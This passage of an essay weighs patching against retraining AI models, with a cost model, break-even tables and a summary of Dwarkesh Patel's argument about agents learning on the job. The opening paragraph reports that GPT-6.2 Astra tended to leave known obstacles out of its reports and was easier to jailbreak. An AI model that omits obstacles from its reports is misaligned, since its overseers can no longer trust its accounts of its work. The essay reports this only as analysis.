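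OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to company statements that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also noticed that the model had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests. Even a new model therefore needed a late correction. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't mention whether OpenAI built GPT-6.2 from the shelved GPT-6.1, so we can't tell whether the seven weeks went into repairing that model or replacing it.

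### How many patches cost as much as retraining?

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on testing. Suppose retraining costs 100 units, including its evaluation, and each patch costs 1. Each new patch also requires a test of every earlier one, at 0.1 per test. The total cost of $n$ patches is

$$n + 0.1 \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The first 36 patches use 99 units and the 37th brings the total to 103.6, so a team that expects at least 37 faults would do better to retrain. Without re-testing, patching would use no more units than retraining up to the 100th patch.

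If retraining removes only half the faults, the developer still has to patch the rest and check that those patches don't bring back the faults that retraining removed. Retraining then saves only the work of patching half the faults, so the break-even point doubles.

| Cost of each re-test | Retraining removes every fault | Retraining removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 faults | 74 faults |
| 0.01 | 74 faults | 148 faults |
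| 0 | 101 faults | 202 faults |

Retraining is also less worthwhile if it introduces new faults. If it removes every old fault but adds ten new ones that need patches, the break-even point at the original testing cost rises from 37 to 49.

All these figures assume that the developer knows how many faults there will be. Faults actually turn up one at a time, and money already spent on patches is no reason to retrain. After 36 patches, the next one costs 4.6 units and retraining still costs 100, so retraining makes sense only if many more faults are coming. A developer who can't predict this can use a rule from the ski-rental problem, in which someone must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. The developer keeps patching until the next patch would take total spending past the price of retraining, and then retrains. If retraining ends the faults, this rule never costs more than twice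 as much as the best choice in hindsight. Here it costs at most 199 units, in a case where the best choice would have cost 100.

Whether the faults share a cause matters more to the choice than any of these prices. If one bad reward caused 40 faults, retraining with a better reward might remove nearly all of them, but it may remove very few if each fault has a separate cause.

### Will better models need to learn from use at all?

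Some researchers expect the problem to fade as models improve. AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes their view, and argues against it, in his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. These researchers think reinforcement learning on millions of checkable tasks will produce agents that can learn any job within a single session. A new employee may need six months to become useful, but a future model could perhaps hold six months of experience in its context. Developers would then never have to train lessons from use into the weights.

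Patel mainly objects that this kind of training needs tasks an agent can repeat thousands of times under identical conditions. A thousand agents can work on copies of the same code, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon's live site. He thinks this partly explains why agents have been slower to learn to use computers than to program. Developers can build copies of websites, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case, and either may take months or years to produce a result.

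He also doubts that a growing context can replace learning in the weights. People compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere, and a context that grew with every user would become unmanageable. He estimates that a laboratory already uses 30% to 50% of its computing to serve users, and that almost none of that activity improves the model.

The optimists may be right about the refund agent, because the shop's 500-dollar limit fits in one sentence and a better model should follow it more reliably. Patel's argument is stronger for judgement that nobody has written down, such as which photos of cracked screens are convincing. But it doesn't settle whether a developer should put the logs into a nightly patch or into next year's full training run. It also barely covers false lessons, such as those Kongsilp's agents learned from polite customers.

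Retraining, like patching, is harder when tasks can't be repeated. A new round of reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, just as Critical Step Optimization needs reruns. A shop can build a simulated customer and manager for either purpose, but a law firm can't hold the same trial twice, so its agent would have to learn from a few real cases with either method.
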